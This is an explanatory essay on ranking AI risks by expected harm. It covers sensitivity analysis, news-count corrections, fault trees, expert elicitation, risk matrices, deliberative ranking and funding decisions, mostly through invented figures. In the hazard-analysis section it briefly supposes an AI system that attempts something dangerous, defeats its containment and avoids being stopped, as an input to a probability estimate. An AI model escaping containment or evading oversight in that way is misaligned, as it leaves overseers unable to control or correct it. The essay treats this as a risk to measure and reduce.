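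To find out how much people mind, the agency could tell a representative sample of the public about the 2% rate and ask how bad a false accusation is compared with a late payment that costs a family the same amount. If most people considered the accusation three times as bad, the agency would have a good reason to deal with accusations first, even if late payments cost families twice as much in total. It should record that preference separately from its estimate of the harm, because the number of wrongly accused families would still be about 10,000.

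## How to rank AI risks by estimated harm and still use attention data

Anyone who ranks AI risks by expected harm has to write down probabilities and severities, and many of these will be rough guesses. A good procedure keeps the guesses visible, so that other people can check how far the ranking depends on them. It has six steps:

1. Define each risk narrowly enough that one agency or company could act on it, such as voice-cloning fraud against bank customers, and count each event under only one risk. The boundaries affect the ranking. If an assessor split a scoring error with an expected harm of 500 evenly among ten industries, each entry would have only 50.
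2. Use the same time span for every risk. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 1% over ten years, so mixing yearly and ten-year figures would distort the order.
3. Estimate frequency (or probability) and severity as ranges. If a scoring program makes 8,000 to 12,000 errors a year and each does 0.04 to 0.06 units of harm, the yearly harm is between 320 and 720. The true total is probably well inside those limits, because reaching either one would take two extreme values at once. A computer can draw thousands of random pairs from the two ranges to show which totals are most likely.
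4. Record exposure. If the program makes 10,000 errors in 1 million applications, its error rate is 1%. If lenders later use the same program on 2 million applications, the assessor can double the estimate without waiting for complaints.
5. Mark the quality of the evidence for each estimate, for example as strong (complete records), moderate (a sample or experiment) or weak (expert judgment alone). The assessor should not lower an estimate because its evidence is weak, since that would push every unprecedented danger down the list.
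6. Rank the risks by average expected harm, then move each estimate to the ends of its range and see whether the order changes. Risks that easily swap places belong in the same tier, as the top few in the Delphi study would.

The check in step six is a form of sensitivity analysis, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as promising when there are no past outcomes to test a model against. If the result barely changes when one estimate varies widely, errors in that estimate matter less. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and focuses on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where past outcomes are scarcest.

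### Correcting the article counts

In the invented example, the vivid crash (A) had 2,000 articles a year, the diffuse scoring error (B) had 100 and the catastrophe (C) had 300. Dividing the articles by the number of articles per case gives the number of cases, and multiplying by severity gives the harm:

- **Risk A:** 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 events, and 50 × 1 = 50 units of harm.
- **Risk B:** 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 cases, and 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 units of harm.

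This puts A and B in the right order, but someone has to count cases independently to know that B gets one article per 100 cases. Auditors could recheck 10,000 of the 1 million applications. If they found 100 errors, the total number of errors would be about 10,000, probably between 8,000 and 12,000.

An assessor who has a recent audit doesn't need the article count. The count is more useful between audits, when a rise from 100 articles to 150 might mean errors had risen to 15,000. But one newspaper investigation could also add 50 articles without any new errors, so the assessor would have to repeat the audit regularly, just as Google should have kept rechecking its flu estimates.

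The correction doesn't work for C because the catastrophe has never happened, so articles per case can't be calculated. If an assessor used A's figure of 40 articles per case, C's 300 articles would imply 7.5 catastrophes a year.

### How one probability can change the order

C would do 1,000,000 units of harm if it happened, so its expected harm depends on its yearly probability. The table shows the results for probabilities from 0.001% to 1%.

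| Yearly probability of C | Expected harm of C | Order of the three risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | B, A, C |
| 0.01% | 100 | B, C, A |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | C, B, A |
| 1% | 10,000 | C, B, A |

Risk C ranks above A if its probability exceeds 0.005%, and above B if it exceeds 0.05%. An assessor can therefore decide which risk comes first without knowing C's exact probability, as long as the evidence shows whether that probability is above or below 0.05%.

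The way an assessor combines expert estimates can also change the ranking. If three experts estimate C's probability at 0.001%, 0.01% and 1%, using the median gives C an expected harm of 100, below B's. Using the average, about 0.34%, gives about 3,400, far above B's. If the three experts are equally credible, the average is the right figure for expected harm. But nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate, so the assessor should publish the individual estimates and closely examine that expert's reasons.

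### What better evidence is worth

Better evidence is valuable when it could change a decision. Suppose an agency can afford one programme, which would halve a year's harm from either B or C. It thinks C's probability is equally likely to be 0.001% or 1%, which gives an average expected harm of about 5,000 units. The agency chooses C because that programme would prevent about 2,500 units on average, compared with 250 for B.

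If the true probability is 0.001%, however, the programme for C prevents only five units of harm, 245 fewer than if the agency had chosen B. A study that revealed the true probability would avoid this loss half the time, so on average it would prevent about 122 more units of harm, which is more than twice A's yearly total.

Another thousand speculative articles about C would not help the agency decide unless they contained new evidence about C's probability. A more precise figure for A would not help either, since A is not one of the options.

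Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a slow way to learn C's probability. Even if the chance were 1% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. Useful evidence has to come from studying the steps that could lead to one.

### Hazard analysis before deployment

Engineers break an unprecedented accident into smaller failures they can test or estimate. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from one failure through the safeguards that might stop it. Jackson and colleagues identify the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both methods. Critics disputed the tiny probabilities it estimated.

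For C, an analyst might identify three failures that must all occur: an AI system attempts something dangerous, its containment fails, and nobody stops it in time. If each has a 10% chance in a given year and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if any system that can defeat its containment can also avoid being stopped, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Wrongly assuming independence would then make the estimate of C's expected harm ten times too small.

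Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their estimates as independent, rarely with good grounds. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Checking every pair of estimates for a link quickly becomes difficult with more estimates, since ten form 45 pairs.

These methods also require analysts to know how a system could fail. That is easier for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system that people use in many settings. An analysis that covers only some of the ways a system could fail gives a lower bound on the risk. Lower bounds can help analysts compare precautions, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Like the lower bounds from incident databases, they can also rank risks in the wrong order.

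Some AI developers have committed to this kind of analysis by signing the safety chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). They agree to identify the large-scale risks from their most advanced models, write scenarios for each one and report their assessment to the office before release. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the companies should use their test results and risk models to estimate each risk's probability and severity.

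The code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts have not agreed on any. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

### Where the probabilities come from

Someone still has to estimate numbers such as the 10% for failed containment. Few specialists understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, such as biology or computer security. Forecasters with good records could make these estimates instead, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much a particular model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

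Some researchers now ask language models to answer as experts, which is inexpensive and has sometimes produced estimates close to those of real experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because it relies on AI systems to judge the dangers of AI. A model's answers also reflect its training data.

Attention can influence specialists too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. An assessor can reduce this problem by asking about each step separately, collecting answers before any discussion and showing the experts any available test results. When there is little evidence, even careful questioning will leave a wide range of estimates.

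### Mandatory incident reports

Incident reports can replace some of the guesswork about harms that already happen. Companies that sign the EU code also commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts considered 27 safety measures. Incident reporting and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreeing that they would be effective, depending on the risk. Risk assessment before deployment came close, at 70% to 86%. These figures reflect experts' expectations and don't measure how much harm the measures prevented.

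Mandatory reports improve a ranking because companies have to report even incidents too dull for the news. But they miss unnoticed failures and, if the rule covers only serious incidents, thousands of small scoring errors. Jackson and colleagues add that incident records often leave out what the AI system contributed. A useful report would therefore include the system's role, the severity of the harm and how many times people used the system, so that assessors could calculate an incident rate.

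### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying probability by severity. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating in each cell, such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these ratings can be seriously misleading.

The simplest matrix has two levels each for likelihood and severity. It rates a risk as high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. A and B are frequent but mild, while C is rare but severe, so all three would probably get a medium rating, even though their expected harms in the original example were 50, 500 and 1,000. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

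A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, while one with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 gets a medium rating, even though the first has an expected harm of 0.14 and the second only 0.065. Cox showed that following a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the more severe risks are also the rarer ones.

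Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that could spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were rarer (rank correlation of −0.81). Risks in the low category differed a thousandfold, but no real infection rated low had a higher risk than one rated medium. They found such reversals only when they added artificial cases that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that risk matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them.

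People also find matrices hard to read. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested 2,699 people in two experiments. In the first, people shown a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, little better than the 7.2 for people who read a short paragraph instead.

The levels on those matrices were numbered 1 to 5, although each level was five times the one before. In the second experiment, some people saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, which raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. Colours can also mislead people. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, found that people preferred changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to have this preference.

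A risk matrix may be good enough for a first sort of a long list. But once an assessor has numerical ranges, putting them into a few coloured cells discards information needed for the ranking.

### Letting people rank the risks after studying them

Deciding how many privacy breaches are as bad as a broken leg requires a value judgment, which experts have no special authority to make. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) developed a way for laypeople or other groups to make such judgments after studying the evidence. Experts choose the risks and describe each one on a summary sheet in the same format, with facts such as the average number of deaths a year, the worst likely accident and how well scientists understand the danger.

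A typical session lasts five or six hours. Each participant first reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone. Participants also say which facts matter most to them, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from those answers. If someone ranks a risk first but it comes eighth in the calculated ranking, she may have overlooked a figure or may care about something the sheet leaves out. The participants then discuss the risks and agree on a group ranking. Finally, each participant ranks the risks alone again, so anyone who disagrees with the group can say so.

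Florig and colleagues created a test case with 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious school. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of it with 218 risk managers. The managers' own rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated rankings, and different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which facts mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks the researchers called high-variance.

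Those participants were professionals, but the method has also worked with members of the public. In workshops in 2012, three groups totaling 26 Americans ranked ten disasters and attacks. Depending on the group, the average correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.15 to 0.44 at the start and 0.54 to 0.77 by the end. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the method with a national survey on the same subject and found that the method led to better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

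The workshop participants disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which one group ranked first and another sixth. They argued mainly about how likely it was. An AI catastrophe would probably be hard to rank for the same reason, because discussion can help people weigh different harms but can't supply a missing probability. Organisers could ask participants to rank such a risk twice, once assuming a low probability and once assuming a high one.

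### Using attention as an alarm

Assessors can use news stories, posts and comments to decide what to investigate, but only the results of the investigation should change the estimate of harm. A detailed complaint from someone with direct experience should be enough to prompt an investigation, as should a report of a new type of harm or a sharp rise in coverage of a subject compared with its usual level.

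The assessor should first check whether all the articles describe the same event, campaign or published statistic. If the alarm still seems worth pursuing, the assessor should then collect evidence that does not depend on publicity, such as company records, a random sample of cases or a test of the system.

An alarm can justify an investigation even if it is probably false. Suppose a complaint has a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would cost users $2 million. If an investigation would find the fault in time to prevent the loss, it is worth up to $100,000 (0.05 × $2 million).

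Systems that nobody has complained about need checking too, because some risks may never raise an alarm. An agency with capacity for 20 investigations a year could use 15 for alarms and five for randomly chosen systems without complaints. If after four years it had found serious faults in 24 of 60 alarms and eight of 20 random checks, the rate would be 40% in both groups, which would suggest that attention was not helping it find faulty systems.

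### Reporting public concern separately

An assessor can publish expected harm and public concern side by side without adding them together. In this version of the invented example, the assessor has given a representative sample of people the evidence to read, then asked which risk they would address first.

| | Risk A (vivid) | Risk B (diffuse) | Risk C (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly exposure | 5 million journeys | 1 million applications | Unknown |
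| Expected harm per year | 40 to 60 | 320 to 720 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Evidence on frequency or probability | Strong (crash records) | Moderate (audit) | Weak (expert judgment) |
| Possible rank by harm | 2nd or 3rd | 1st or 2nd | 1st, 2nd or 3rd |
| Share who would address it first | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Articles, used only as an alarm | 2,000 | 100 | 300 |

In the table, B's estimated harm is higher than A's throughout their ranges, although slightly more people would address A first. Officials could still choose A, but everyone could see how much more harm B is estimated to do.

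Keeping the columns separate also helps avoid double counting. If the severity estimate already includes victims' distress, a combined score could count that distress again as public concern.

### Deciding what to fund

The best use of the next million dollars depends on both the size of each risk and how much of its harm the money could prevent, so the largest risk is not always the best one to fund. The following figures are invented and use C's original probability of 0.1%.

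| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 50 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share that another $1 million would prevent | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| **Harm prevented** | **20** | **250** | **10** |

B is the best choice even though C has twice its expected harm. If C's probability were 1%, the money would prevent 100 units of harm from C, which is still less than the 250 it would prevent from B. The funding decision can therefore be more certain than the ranking of the risks, and studying C's probability would not change that decision. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that risk models may give very different figures for yearly damage but lead to the same choice of precautions.

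Another million dollars tends to prevent a smaller share of a risk's harm when others already work on that risk, because the first million usually pays for the easiest improvements. If carmakers already spend heavily on preventing crashes, more money for crash prevention may achieve little, while a neglected risk may still have cheap solutions. But a risk can also look small because existing work controls it, as with some of the problems that the EPA's staff ranked low, so an agency should estimate what would happen if that work stopped.

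The Delphi study gives limited help with these questions. Saeri and colleagues asked who should be responsible for each risk, and the experts mostly named governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Their answers do not show whether any of these groups are addressing the risks. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce.

Their mitigation scenario offers a hint, since the experts expected it to reduce the chance of catastrophe about twice as much for competitive dynamics as for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues caution that a larger reduction may simply reflect a higher starting point. These two risks started at about the same level, so that does not explain the difference, although the scenario's brief description might. The researchers suggest that a catastrophic risk that available tools cannot reduce may need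 a different response, such as restricting deployment.
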